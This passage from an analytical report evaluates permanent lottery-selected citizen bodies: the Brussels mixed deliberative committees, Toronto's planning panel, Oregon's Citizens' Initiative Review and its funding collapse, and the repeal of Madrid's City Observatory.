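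The assembly is also less legally secure than the word "permanent" suggests. The council decision that created it in 2021 stays in force until the council changes it. But the assembly's right to submit a bill also depends on the council's rules of procedure, which were labelled for the 2020–2026 term (Conseil de Paris, 2021). A new French city council has six months to adopt its own rules, so the councillors elected in March had until the end of September to decide whether to keep article 15, which covers this right. They could keep the assembly but remove its right to submit a bill, which distinguishes it from Ostbelgien's assembly.

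## What happens when citizens and legislators sit on the same committee?

The Paris homelessness group agreed on 43 recommendations before working with politicians to write its bill. In Brussels, politicians take part from the first day. Two parliaments there can set up mixed committees, officially called *commissions délibératives* ("deliberative committees"), in which citizens chosen by lottery work in small groups with the legislators who will later have to deal with the results.

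The larger of the two is the bilingual parliament of the Brussels region, which has about 1.2 million inhabitants. It handles matters such as housing, transport and the environment, and its mixed committees have 45 citizens and 15 legislators. The other parliament oversees the city's French-speaking institutions in education, health care and culture, and its mixed committees have 36 citizens and 12 legislators. Legislators therefore hold a quarter of the seats on the mixed committees of both parliaments.

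Ecolo, the French-speaking Green party, borrowed the idea from Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012. Magali Plovie, an Ecolo legislator, first proposed a version in 2017. It failed, partly because few of her colleagues wanted citizens in their committees and partly because her plan for sharing power between citizens and legislators violated the constitution, as she explains in Mehr Demokratie's *An incredible instrument*. Two years later Ecolo joined the regional government, and Plovie, now president of the French-speaking parliament, submitted a revised plan. On 13 December 2019, 60 of the 85 regional legislators present voted for it and 25 abstained, according to Reuchamps in *Belgium's experiment in permanent forms of deliberative democracy*. The French-speaking parliament made the same change. Both parliaments only had to amend their own rules of procedure, so neither passed a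 law.

### From the invitation to the recommendations

A topic can come from the legislators or from a proposal signed by 1,000 residents. The parliament then writes to 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over, including foreigners on the population registers, and fills the citizens' seats by a stratified lottery among those who register. The legislators are the members of the standing committee that already deals with the subject. Plovie worked for a public anti-poverty service between two spells in parliament, and the support for participants reflects that experience. For example, the organisers provide childcare, and people who speak neither French nor Dutch can bring a relative.

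In the information phase, members attend an introductory evening and hear from experts. In the deliberation phase, they draft proposals in groups of seven or eight, each with a facilitator. A regional committee of 60 would split into eight groups, each with about two legislators and five or six citizens. In the recommendation phase, members amend the proposals and vote on them. The debates take four days, spread over three or four weekends, and the vote follows within two weeks, according to Aerts and Grandjean's *L'institutionnalisation (in)achevée du tirage au sort en Belgique* (2025). Each committee costs around €100,000, according to the regional parliament's entry in an OECD public-sector database, *Deliberative Committees (Commissions délibératives)*.

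Legislators tended to take control in full sessions, so over time the organisers moved more of the discussion into small groups and added preparatory sessions for citizens only.

### Whose vote counts

The citizens vote first, by secret ballot, on each recommendation. The legislators then vote in public. Only the legislators' votes have formal effect, and a recommendation passes if an absolute majority of them supports it, even if every citizen voted against it. Reuchamps says the secret ballot is meant to shield citizens from public pressure. Voting first gives the citizens a little influence, because the legislators have to take a position after the citizens have stated theirs.

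The reason for this inequality is Article 33 of the Belgian constitution, under which all powers come from the nation and people exercise them only as the constitution lays down. Since 1985 the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, has read this as establishing a purely representative system, in which citizens can make binding decisions only by voting in elections. In 2023 Brussels's French-speaking parliament, the Parlement francophone bruxellois, asked constitutional lawyers whether citizens on a mixed committee could have the same voting rights as legislators. It published the discussion, but the citizens' vote is still advisory.

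The rules of Belgium's federal lower house go further. They require mixed committees to have a majority among the citizens as well as among the legislators to decide anything, which would give the citizens a veto. Aerts and Grandjean point out that this seems to ignore the constitutional limit. The house has never convened such a committee, so the rule remains untested.

In Brussels, legislators may be asked to explain themselves when they overrule the citizens. The wording that Parlement francophone bruxellois (2023) quotes in a legal note invites legislators to give reasons, but does not require it, and applies only if an absolute majority of the citizens present voted one way and a majority of the legislators voted the other way or abstained. Reuchamps, writing soon after the rule change, described a stronger duty, under which legislators had to explain any vote against, or abstention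 on, a recommendation that most citizens supported.

Suppose 40 of the 45 citizens support a recommendation and the legislators vote 8 to 7 against it. The recommendation fails, and the eight opponents are invited to explain their votes. If one of them switches sides, it passes, and the seven remaining opponents don't have to explain because most legislators agreed with the citizens. If the 12 legislators on a French-speaking committee split 6 to 6, the recommendation fails without a majority opposing it, so on a literal reading of the rules nobody would have to explain, even if every citizen had supported it.

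### The committees so far

The first mixed committee began in spring 2021. *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy* (Simon and Vrydagh, 2023) describes the first five committees and some of their problems.

| Topic | Parliament | Criticism or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing the 5G mobile network | Regional | Critics accused Ecolo of using the committee to avoid blame for a policy its voters disliked |
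| Homelessness | Regional | The residents who had proposed the topic disowned the committee after parliament reworded it |
| Citizens' role in a crisis | French-speaking | The parliament had few powers over the subject, and Dutch speakers could not take part |
| Biodiversity in the city | Regional | The proposers disowned it, and some legislators tried to keep one site off the agenda |
| Training that combines school and work | French-speaking | The subject was technical and attracted little public attention |

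Aerts and Grandjean counted a sixth committee by November 2025, without naming its topic.

The crisis committee shows how little a mixed committee can do with a poor question. Its members had to consider how far, and in what way, Brussels citizens saw their role in preventing, communicating about, managing and evaluating a crisis. Plovie (2022) wrote the official follow-up report, *Suivi des recommandations édictées par la commission délibérative relative à la thématique*. She had also proposed the model and presided over the parliament that used it, so she was reporting on the success of her own idea.

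The biodiversity committee shows more about how legislators behave when a recommendation threatens them. It started with a proposal from residents, who withdrew their support after Parliament rewrote the question without consulting them. The committee went ahead, and its citizen members drafted a recommendation to protect the Friche Josaphat, a former railway yard that had grown wild, where the regional government planned to build housing.

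This upset legislators from the Parti Socialiste, one of the governing parties. According to Simon and Vrydagh, the legislators pressed the head of the facilitation team to tell participants that the site was not up for discussion and that no recommendation could mention it. The facilitators refused.

The Socialists could legitimately have stopped the recommendation by persuading enough legislators to vote against it. But they would have had to oppose it in public, right after the citizens had voted, and perhaps explain why. Keeping the site off the agenda would have spared them that. The voting rules don't protect against such pressure because they apply only to proposals that reach a vote. In this case the protection came from a contractor willing to displease members of the parliament that was paying for the work.

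### Do legislators defend what they helped to write?

Plovie's main argument for mixed committees is that when citizens deliberate alone, legislators treat the recommendations as something from outside and don't defend them after the vote. A legislator who has heard the same experts as the citizens and argued over the same wording knows what a recommendation is for. In Brussels, the same standing committee also handles the follow-up, so its members can't easily claim they don't understand the recommendations.

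The regional parliament's entry in the OECD database seems to support her, since it lists about 69% of recommendations as being implemented. This is an organiser's figure from 2022, when only three regional committees had met. The voting rule also raises the figure, because a recommendation that most legislators oppose fails before it can count as unimplemented. An assembly of citizens alone would have sent those recommendations to parliament and recorded them as rejections.

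Wallonia, Belgium's southern region, provides a better test. Its parliament adopted the Brussels model in 2020 and held its first mixed committee in 2023–24, with 30 citizens and 10 legislators meeting over five days. Only people entitled to vote in Walloon elections could serve, which excluded foreigners and anyone under 18. As in Brussels, the citizens' votes were advisory. The committee was asked how to involve Walloons in decisions permanently, drawing on the Ostbelgien model. The question came from Cap Démocratie, a group that wanted to import that model. The group addressed the committee and, unlike the petitioners in Brussels, helped parliament to reword its question. That avoided a quarrel, but it let campaigners for one answer help frame the question.

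At first, the legislators behaved as Plovie would have predicted. When the Walloon parliament examined the recommendations in April 2024, every legislator who had sat on the committee defended them, according to Victor Lauret and Stephen Boucher in Democracy Technologies, whose own firm facilitated the committee. They describe one legislator insisting on clearer wording for a far-fetched proposal so that colleagues wouldn't have to guess what it meant. Marie-Martine Schyns, who chaired the committee, promised that its members would be "the guardians of the recommendations" whatever the outcome of the coming election.

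The June 2024 election produced a new majority, and Aerts and Grandjean found that nothing further came of the recommendations. In September a legislator asked the new minister-president, the head of the regional government, what the government would do about them. The minister-president seemed surprised and replied that they were parliament's responsibility. Schyns's party, Les Engagés, had joined the new government, so partisan opposition doesn't fully explain the inaction.

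Mixing did create defenders, but they were individual legislators, and their institutions didn't share their commitment. The timing was also unlucky, because the recommendations arrived only two months before an election. A committee that reported early in a term would give its legislators several years to push for the results, which would test the argument for mixing more fairly than Wallonia could.

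### Do legislators dominate?

Legislators know the subject, the procedure and how to argue in public. They are also used to amending texts line by line, which few citizens have done. Lauret and Boucher thought that this gave legislators an advantage in the last phase of the Walloon committee, and that the setting increased it. The members met in a parliamentary chamber with fixed tables and individual microphones, which discouraged shy people from speaking.

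The best evidence from Brussels comes from Simon and Vrydagh, who observed deliberations and interviewed 14 people, including eight legislators. They found that most legislators tried to strike a balance, but some had disproportionate influence despite their good intentions and the presence of facilitators. Several didn't know whether they were supposed to lead the discussion or listen. Once members moved from small groups to the plenary vote, the legislators returned to party lines and debated the wording for so long that they bored the citizens. Simon and Vrydagh concluded that the recommendations may belong more to the politicians than to the citizens.

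They don't measure speaking time or trace who proposed what, and they list none of the citizens among their interviewees. Their work is good evidence that domination occurred, but it can't show how often. One legislator told them that everyone was "on the same level" when working with citizens, though this would be more convincing coming from a citizen.

The parliament's own assessment supports this. Its OECD entry lists citizens' understanding of the process and the role of the legislators as the two main problems in the early committees. The organisers considered the first solved but admitted that the second was not. This admission deserves more weight than the praise around it, because an organisation has little reason to exaggerate faults when presenting its own work.

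The satisfaction figures are much more positive. According to *New form of Citizens Assembly*, a leaflet from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, 95% of legislators said citizens contributed to effective and constructive discussions, and 82% of citizens felt they understood the political system better. Among all participants, 97% said the debates were respectful and took everyone's opinion into account. Plovie adds that almost 90% of citizens had a more positive image of legislators and politics afterward.

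These figures all come from the organisers. Two of the leaflet's three authors worked for the French-speaking parliament, and the leaflet doesn't give the number of people who answered. The five committees it covers had seats for 207 citizens and 69 legislators, so the 95% is a share of at most 69 people. The questions also don't measure domination. A citizen can find a discussion respectful and learn a lot from it even if the final text mostly reflects what two experienced politicians at the table thought was realistic.

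Studies of mixed groups in other countries have reached conflicting results, with politicians dominating in some and holding back in others. Lauret and Boucher cite research in which politicians did not harm the discussion when they were a very small minority. That finding may not apply when they hold a quarter of the seats.

In Brussels, it is hard to tell how much the legislators change what the citizens want, because the citizens never produce a text of their own. The Paris group had one before the joint drafting began. A mixed committee may drop an idea in the first hour because a legislator calls it unworkable, and leave no record of it. The separate votes help a little because they show any recommendation that the citizens supported and the legislators defeated. Simon and Vrydagh suggest that politicians could instead take part in the expert hearings or help organise the process, leaving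 the citizens to deliberate alone. That would lose some of the personal commitment that Plovie values, but outsiders could see what the citizens wanted before the politicians changed it.

Many of the people who evaluate these committees have also been involved in them. Aerts and Grandjean complain that the academics who promoted selection by lottery in Belgium often go on to supervise and even evaluate the resulting bodies. Grandjean and Reuchamps both sat on the expert committee that accompanied the Walloon trial.

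### Brussels after the 2024 elections

The June 2024 elections left Brussels without a new government for well over a year. The outgoing ministers stayed on to handle routine business, according to the Belgian political research centre CRISP (2026). The French-speaking parliament did not debate its new government's programme until February 2026 (Parlement francophone bruxellois, *Séance plénière du mercredi 25 février 2026*, 2026).

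The mixed committees belong to the parliaments, which kept working. In July 2025 both parliaments advertised for four experts to supervise future committees, and 27 people applied. The regional parliament made its appointments that September and the French-speaking one followed in November, for two-year terms, according to Parlement francophone bruxellois' *Séance plénière du vendredi 7 novembre 2025* (2025). Both parliaments therefore probably intend to keep the model.

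The parliaments have used mixed committees much less than the founders expected. Reuchamps wrote that each parliament would hold one committee a year, which would have made about ten by the end of 2025. Aerts and Grandjean counted six, five of which had taken place by January 2023. The slowdown therefore began well before the elections, while Ecolo was still in government.

No legislators sit on the Brussels climate assembly, which the region's environment agency set up at the government's request. Its first 100 members, chosen by lottery, began work in February 2023. Each year a new group takes a new theme and advises the government over four sessions. The first group dealt with housing and the second with food, according to Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report*. After the first year, the organisers cut the membership to 70 and spent the savings on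 recruiting a more diverse group, including more young people.

The ordinance that made the climate assembly permanent came only three months before the elections. A third group, on the circular economy, was due to start in early 2025 and was already budgeted. But Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the assembly, warned in *Belgium* that following up the earlier work would fall to the next government. No new government took office in 2025, and it is unclear whether the third group ever met. Although the climate assembly rested on an ordinance and the mixed committees only on parliamentary rules, the assembly still depended on a government that could take up its advice.

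## What do standing panels with one narrow task achieve?

The panels in Ostbelgien and the mixed committees in Brussels take up a new subject each time, which members have to learn from the beginning. Toronto and Oregon gave their panels one kind of decision to advise on. Toronto's panel commented on the city planners' drafts for two years. Each Oregon panel examines one proposed law shortly before the state votes on it, then writes a page about it for voters.

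### Toronto's planning panel

In September 2015 Toronto's City Planning Division wrote to 12,000 randomly chosen households, about one in 87, to recruit a new panel. OIDP, a network that promotes participatory democracy, counts 503 volunteers, about 4% of the households contacted. A stratified lottery then picked 28 of them to serve as unpaid members. Besides the usual traits, the lottery balanced homeowners and renters, which made sense for a planning panel because the two groups often want different things from new housing.

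The panel's members spent 40 hours over four Saturdays learning about planning from 17 guest speakers before they advised on anything. They then held twelve more day-long meetings, up to November 2017. That much training would be hard to justify for a panel that met once to discuss a single guideline, but this panel could use it on many drafts.

The City of Toronto's *Summary of Results from the Toronto Planning Review Panel Meeting* (2017) shows how planners used the panel on 2 April 2016. Members spent the morning on the Complete Streets Guidelines, a draft policy for designing streets for pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers. They had received reading material in advance. The manager in charge presented the draft, the director of a centre for active transportation and an accessibility expert commented on it, and members questioned all three. Members then discussed what they valued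 in the approach, what could improve it, and how the city should explain it to residents.

None of those questions was about whether the city should take this approach at all. The panel broadly endorsed it. Members wanted more attention to accessibility, such as textured surfaces for people with impaired sight, and more chances for residents to comment when a project reaches their neighbourhood. Support staff wrote up the discussion, put the ideas members had not agreed on in a separate list, and sent the text to every member to correct.

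Members could also add comments under their own names. One of them, Al Eslami, objected that the project's goals did not match how the city was actually developing, and that its economic objectives would sideline the social and environmental ones. This was the most fundamental criticism of the draft in the summary, and it didn't fit any of the three questions.

In the afternoon, the planners tested their consultation materials on the panel, including 16 fictional residents they had invented for a public campaign about the future of downtown. This was closer to market research than deliberation, though it probably helped the planners.

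It is hard to tell whether the panel changed any plan. Participedia, a collaborative online encyclopedia of public participation, calls the panel influential and reports that planners cited its views in their reports to the city council. But the entry gives no example of planners adding, dropping or rewriting a passage on the panel's advice, and it carries a warning that citations are missing. Even a change that matched the panel's advice would be weak evidence of its influence. If the final street guidelines paid more attention to accessibility, for instance, the planners might have got the idea from the expert who spoke that morning.

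Members advised on a plan for parks and recreation facilities in May 2016, and the planners brought it back that November for advice on its progress. This is the best sign that the planners took the panel seriously, because members who had commented in May could see what had become of their comments, and the planners had to face them again.

After the first group finished, the city chose a second group of 32 by lottery. It is unclear when that group stopped meeting, or whether the city decided to end the panel or just let it lapse. Either would have been easy, because the panel served the planning division and the chief planner, Jennifer Keesmaat, had asked its members to join.

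### How an Oregon panel studies a measure

Since 1902, Oregon residents have been able to propose a law or constitutional amendment by petition. If enough voters sign, the whole state votes on it. These proposals, called initiatives, can be long and technical.

John Gastil, who studies political communication, published a book in 2000 arguing that citizens chosen by lottery should evaluate ballot measures for other voters. Two Oregon activists lobbied their legislature to adopt the idea, as Gastil (2017) recounts in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*. A 2009 law allowed a trial, and the nonprofit Healthy Democracy Oregon reviewed two measures in 2010. The next year the legislature made the Citizens' Initiative Review permanent, by 36 votes to 22 in the House and 22 to 8 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens'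 Initiative Review Commission*.

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* puts an 11-member commission in charge of the citizen panels that review ballot initiatives. Six members must have served on a review panel and two must have moderated one. The governor appoints the other three on the recommendation of party leaders in the state senate. The commission chooses which initiatives to review and draws a separate panel of 18 to 24 registered voters for each.

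The lottery matches the panel to the electorate on place of residence, party affiliation, voting history and age, in that order of priority. Party quotas are unusual among these bodies. They come close to selecting members by opinion, as evaluators in Luxembourg recommended, because a voter's party partly predicts their view of a tax or a prison sentence.

A panel meets for three to five consecutive days, for at least 24 hours in total. The initiative's sponsors name two people to argue for it, and the commission names two to argue against it. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of the panelists decides otherwise. Panelists also question independent experts, then draft their findings and vote on them. The advocates can comment on the draft before the panel files it, which gives them a chance to point out factual mistakes. Panelists earn roughly the state's average daily wage. The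 first panels had 24 members and took five days, but later ones had about 20 and took four, partly to save money, according to *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission*, which Puthenpurayil compiled during a fellowship with Healthy Democracy.

Each panel writes a one-page Citizens' Statement with key findings, arguments for the measure and arguments against it, each in 250 words or fewer. The panel can add further policy considerations if three-quarters of its members agree. The Secretary of State, who runs Oregon's elections, prints the page in the official voters' pamphlet and mails it to every registered voter, with a notice that the opinions are not the state's.

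The first statement shows what a panel can add. Measure 73, in 2010, proposed a minimum sentence of 25 years for repeat offenders in four major sex crimes and harsher penalties for repeated drunk driving. The ballot title described this as higher minimum sentences for "certain repeated sex crimes" and incarceration for repeated driving under the influence. The panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3. According to the statements collected in Citizens’ Initiative Review (2021), 20 of the 24 members agreed that the 25-year minimum would also apply to offenders aged 15 to 17, and the opponents warned that the measure could cover sexting. Gastil reports that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered some consequences raised in the hearings.

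Other panels were less united. One backed medical marijuana dispensaries by only 13 to 11, and another opposed private casinos by 17 to 7.

The statements vary in quality, partly because nobody edits them. In 2012, the minority on a corporate tax measure published a sentence that breaks off halfway and turns into a different one. In 2014, a panel listed among its key findings that a measure on open primaries "gives a real choice to more Oregonians", although 14 of the 19 panelists opposed the measure. That finding reads like a campaign slogan, though the law requires key findings to be impartial.

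### How many voters read the statements, and did they change votes?

In 2010 surveys by Gastil and his colleagues, just over 40% of Oregon voters knew of the review, and most of those said they had read the statement. If they reported accurately, between a fifth and two-fifths of voters read it, though Gastil says there is no definitive measure. A later paper from the same research group states that over 40% of Oregon voters "seek out" the review in the pamphlet. It cites a 2020 book that may rely on later elections, but the 40% in 2010 counts everyone who knew of the review, whether or not they read the statement.

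The best evidence on votes concerns Measure 73. *Assessing the electoral impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, by Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, reports an online experiment and a phone survey. In the experiment, some voters read the statement on the measure and others did not. Reading it doubled the number who at least leaned against the measure. In the survey, voters had decided for themselves whether to read the statement. Readers were more likely to oppose the measure, and Gastil describes the association as equally strong, though some of the survey's findings were mixed.

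The phone survey alone could not show that the statement changed anyone's mind. People who already doubted the measure may have been more likely to look for criticism of it, or people who read the whole pamphlet may differ from those who skim it. The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants saw the page and then gave their opinion. A voter at home may skim the page and then see campaign advertisements for the next three weeks.

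Measure 73 passed anyway. A September poll, taken before the campaign, had put support at 67% to 73%. Suppose 25% of voters would oppose a measure without reading the statement, 50% would oppose it after reading the statement, and three in ten voters read the statement. Statewide opposition would then rise by 7.5 points, to 32.5%. Opposition can therefore double among readers without changing the result, although 7.5 points would decide many closer votes.

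Readers of the Measure 73 statement also learned that 21 of the 24 ordinary voters who studied the measure had rejected it. The experiment can't separate the effect of that count from the effect of the arguments. A busy person might reasonably trust the judgment of 24 people who spent five days on the question. But a panel that split 13 to 11 would probably change far fewer votes, however good its reasons.

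### What did readers learn?

The evidence on knowledge is much broader. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues pooled survey experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon and four other states (*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, 2023). They recruited 10,872 registered voters, mostly through an online survey panel, in the month before each election, and excluded anyone who had already seen the statement or the official guide. They randomly assigned what each person read. Participants then judged whether claims about the measure were true and said how sure they were. Each answer scored from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right).

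Reading the statement raised the average score by 0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.24. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader did better than about 57% of people who had not read it. The effect is small but fairly consistent, since 12 of the 13 reviews improved scores.

The paper is less clear about how much more often readers answered correctly. It reports that 44% of the control group and about 60% of readers picked the correct answer, a gap of about 16 points, but also that correct answers rose by about ten points, or 23%. The ten-point figure is probably the one to use, because ten points is 23% of 44. Wrong answers fell by about eight points.

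Results for individual claims were less consistent. Of the 69 claims with enough responses to test, readers did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three. After a correction for testing many claims at once, 21 of the improvements and none of the declines remained significant.

Oregon voters also get an official explanation of each measure. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Explanatory Statement Committees* describes how two supporters, two opponents and a neutral fifth member draft it. The most relevant comparison is therefore between people who read only the official guide and people who also read the citizens' page. In the five reviews that allowed this test, people answered 49% of questions correctly with the guide alone and about 60% with both. Democracy Fund describes an earlier experiment on the 2012 corporate tax measure, which found that the citizens' page also taught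 voters more than an equivalent amount of paid arguments for and against.

Democrats and Republicans learned similar amounts, which is encouraging because people often resist facts that suit the other side. Readers with more faith in public discussion learned somewhat more.

Measure 73 was the only one of the 13 reviews for which the pooled study found no clear evidence that the statement improved readers' knowledge. Gastil had earlier reported that the same statement did improve voters' knowledge of the issue, so the result may depend on which questions the analysis includes and how it scores them. The strongest evidence that a statement changed votes also comes from Measure 73. Some readers may have followed the panel's vote without learning more about the issue.

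Gastil proposed the idea of the review, so he has reason to want it to succeed, but a researcher's hopes are less likely to affect results under random assignment than in interviews or observation. The bigger limitation is that the surveys measured knowledge soon after people read the page. Gastil and colleagues did not follow the same voters over time, so nobody knows how much they remembered when they filled in their ballots.

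### Why the reviews stopped

| General election | Statewide review | Measures, or reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yes | 73 (sentencing) and 74 (medical marijuana) |
| 2012 | Yes | 82 (private casinos) and 85 (corporate tax refunds) |
| 2014 | Yes | 90 (open primaries) and 92 (labels on genetically modified food) |
| 2016 | Yes | The last review before the money ran out |
| 2018 | No | Lack of funding |
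| 2020 | No | Lack of funding |
| 2022 | Unclear | Two initiatives on the ballot |
| 2024 | Unclear | Two initiatives on the ballot |
| 2026 | No | No initiatives on the ballot |

The legislature made the review permanent without paying for it. In 2011 it set the new commission's spending limit at one dollar, and the commission had to return in September 2012, two months before the election, to ask for a higher limit. It got permission to spend $115,000, all of it from gifts and grants. Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Citizens Initiative Review Commission* (2013) called this start "eventful and problematic". The commission had no permanent staff, and Healthy Democracy raised its money and ran most of the reviews under contract. The fiscal office recommended abolishing the commission as a separate agency, reasoning that advocates of the reviews would continue them without the commission.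 The legislature kept the commission and made it semi-independent.

The commission may not take money from political committees, or from the treasuries of companies and unions. This is a sensible protection against capture, because those groups pay for initiative campaigns and would gain most from a favorable statement. But it leaves mainly foundations and individuals as donors. Meyer Memorial Trust (2012), for example, gave $25,000 for the 2012 reviews, and Democracy Fund Voice's *Citizens’ Initiative Review* records a grant of $250,000 to Healthy Democracy's sister organisation in 2015, the year before the last confirmed review. Because the program needs a few large grants every two years, it can fail when one foundation changes its priorities.

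By statute, the commission must decide four months before each general election whether it has enough money for everything the law requires, including printing its page in the pamphlet. If it doesn't, it may not hold any review for that election. A lack of funding prevented statewide reviews in both 2018 and 2020, according to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020).

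A long gap between panels also makes it harder to replace commissioners, who serve only four years. The panelists and moderators from the latest election are supposed to appoint new ones early the following year, and if no panel met, there is nobody to do this. The governor can fill vacancies, but the commission was meant to draw new members from people who had just been through a review.

Oregon legislators have tried both to fund the commission and to abolish it. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 755* (2019) proposed an endowment whose earnings would support the reviews, but in November 2020 the commission still depended entirely on donations. A 2023 bill would have eliminated the commission and several rules on ballot measures. The commission was still in the statute in January 2026.

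Public funding was always possible. Arizona's Clean Elections Commission paid for a review in that state in 2016, according to Puthenpurayil. The $115,000 that Oregon approved for 2011–13 was also a tiny amount for a state budget, although the full cost was probably higher because Healthy Democracy raised money of its own.

By the 2020s the panels also had fewer initiatives to review. Only two citizen initiatives reached the ballot in each of 2022 and 2024, compared with 18 in 2000, according to OPB's *Citizen-driven ballot measures could become more rare under proposals* (2025). None did in 2026, the first even-numbered year without one since 1966. The last petition that might have qualified, a proposal to ban hunting, had 104,262 valid signatures and needed 117,173, as Ballotpedia's *2026 will be the first even-numbered year since 1966 without an initiative* (2026) reports. The commission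 can review only initiatives, so it would have had no work in 2026 even if it had been fully funded. The voters' pamphlet instructions that the Oregon Secretary of State (2026) issued in August still had a section on the commission.

### Advising officials and advising voters

Toronto's planners could still change a draft when the panel saw it, whereas an Oregon panel meets after the wording of a measure is final. Panelists who opposed Oregon's open-primaries measure thought they had found several drafting errors, including one that might eliminate minor parties. They could only warn voters about the errors, while Toronto's panel could have asked the planners to fix such mistakes.

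Officials can't shelve or cherry-pick from a panel's warning to voters, and each voter who finds the page convincing can act on it within weeks. A planner can accept a panel's advice politely and leave the draft unchanged, which is why other places require officials to respond. An electorate can't give reasons for rejecting advice, so there would be little point in requiring it to respond. The main weakness is that many voters don't hear about the advice. In 2010, more than half of Oregon's voters did not know the review existed.

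Advice to voters is also easier to evaluate. Researchers can show the page to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their answers. They can't do that with a planning division that receives one set of comments on one draft. Oregon therefore has much better evidence of an effect than Toronto, but its panels didn't necessarily have more influence.

The two arrangements also differ in who has a reason to pay for them. Toronto's city government funded a panel that its own planners had asked for, and could keep funding it as long as they found the comments useful. In Oregon, the benefit is spread across the whole electorate, so no single voter gains enough to fund a review. According to Puthenpurayil, the well-funded groups that sponsor initiatives have been less welcoming of the reviews, because an independent page in the pamphlet competes with their advertising.

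## Does a legal basis protect a citizens' council when the government changes?

A legal basis did not stop new governments in Madrid and Vorarlberg from acting against lottery-selected bodies. Madrid created its council under the highest rank of city law, but the next majority moved to repeal it within a year of its first meeting. Vorarlberg wrote support for participation into its state constitution, but twelve years later a new coalition closed the office that ran its panels. Oregon's review commission had a funding problem instead, and stayed in state law even in years when it had no money to convene a panel.

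### Madrid's City Observatory

Ahora Madrid, a left-wing party with roots in Spain's 2011 protest movement, took over Madrid's city government in 2015. It launched Decide Madrid, a website where residents propose policies and support each other's proposals. A proposal needed support from 1% of residents, about 27,000 people, to go to a citywide vote. Only two had reached that threshold by 2018, according to Participedia's *El Observatorio de la Ciudad (The City Observatory)* (2020). The threshold also favored proposals with good campaigns, which were not necessarily the best ones.

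The regulation of 29 January 2019 offered another route by turning the City Observatory into a permanent body of 49 residents, chosen by lottery for one year, who could send proposals from the website to a citywide vote. The original plan was for 57 members, but the Socialists (PSOE) had the number cut so it would not match the city council's 57 seats, Gacetín Madrid (2019) reported. Only Ahora Madrid and the PSOE voted for the regulation.

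The city wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,135 acceptances, a rate of just under 4%. According to Montero Vilar, who sat on the Observatory, 336 of the volunteers were aged 54 to 68 and only 135 were aged 16 to 31. The second draw corrected for age, sex and area of the city, but not for education or nationality. None of the full members were immigrants, although immigrants make up about 15% of the city's population. In *Did you win?* (2020), Ganuza and Menéndez-Blanco, who observed the first two sessions, also found that about 74% of the members who answered a questionnaire already knew Decide Madrid, compared with 34% of the city's residents.

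The members had to start with the most popular proposal on the website, even if it had far fewer than 27,000 supporters. A simple majority could send it unchanged to a citywide vote. A rewritten version needed the votes of 80% of the members, or 40 of the 49, according to the slides they saw at their first meeting (Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Observatorio de la Ciudad* (2019)). They could also examine any city policy and recommend improvements. The Observatory could not adopt a policy itself, but it could put one before every voter without asking the city council. None of the other six bodies had a comparable power. The city government had publicly promised to hold the votes.

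Mayor Manuela Carmena welcomed the Observatory's members on 30 March 2019, and they began work on a proposal to make Madrid friendlier to children. Her side lost its majority in the May election. At their second meeting, on 8 June, the members heard two experts, both in favour of the proposal, and then voted it down. They had received a pile of unedited documents only days earlier. Observers thought the members felt unready to decide, which was reasonable given how little help they had. There is no sign that the Observatory ever sent a proposal to a citywide vote.

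### How the new majority repealed it

The conservative Partido Popular (PP) and the liberal Ciudadanos formed the new city government with support from the far-right Vox. Within weeks of the June meeting, they announced that the Observatory would close.

Carmena's government had expected opposition, so it chose an organic regulation, the highest form of city law. The new government therefore couldn't simply stop convening the members. It had to consult the public, collect legal opinions, allow time for formal objections and take the repeal through a committee and the full city council. The committee voted on 14 February 2020, almost nine months after the election, and the full city council was due to vote later that month.

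The Observatory kept meeting during those months, with less and less support from the city. The city let the facilitators' contract run out and gave the job to its own civil servants. It also shut out most outside observers and stopped publishing information about the members' work. Most members kept coming. The city's repeal memo, Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Memoria de análisis de impacto normativo de la derogación del Reglamento Orgánico* (2019), lists the attendance fees the city paid. At €65 per member, the fees imply that 46 and 47 members attended the first two sessions and 43 attended each of the two that autumn, when they knew the government wanted to abolish the body.

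The public consultation ran from 11 to 25 November 2019 and drew 201 comments. The most popular comments defended the lottery-selected body, as Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Consulta pública previa sobre el proyecto de derogación del Reglamento Orgánico* (2019) records. The top comment had 29 votes for and none against. These numbers are tiny and come from people who already used the website, so they are weak evidence of what Madrid as a whole wanted. The consultation was also badly designed. None of its six questions asked whether the city should repeal the regulation, and several commenters complained that the questions mixed up the existing Observatory with its planned replacement.

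### The arguments for and against repeal

Begoña Villacís, the deputy mayor, defended the repeal in committee (full debate in Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2020). She first argued that the Observatory was supposed to be a transparency tool. The city had created a body of that name in 2006 to evaluate its own services and publish the results, and its transparency ordinance still described the Observatory that way. Carmena's government had reused the name and legal framework to save time, which left the new body open to this objection. The objection is a weak reason to abolish the lottery, though, since the city council could have moved the 49 members to a body with another name.

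Villacís also said residents already had enough ways to participate, including Decide Madrid and the local forums in each district. Her government had by then announced changes to the forums, and in June 2021 the PP, Ciudadanos and Vox voted to replace them with "proximity councils", according to Gacetín Madrid (2021). Even with a replacement, the forums were a poor argument for closing another body.

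Her complaint about representativeness was better founded. She said that if a newspaper published an election poll of 49 residents, the parties would call it unrepresentative. A poll of 49 randomly chosen residents would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The Observatory, however, only decided which proposals deserved a public vote, and a small group can do that well. But its members were much more familiar with the previous government's flagship website than other residents were, and Participedia notes that the website's users tend to lean left. Villacís added that the members' Twitter account promoted left-wing politicians and attacked her coalition. Understandably, the new government didn't regard the Observatory as neutral.

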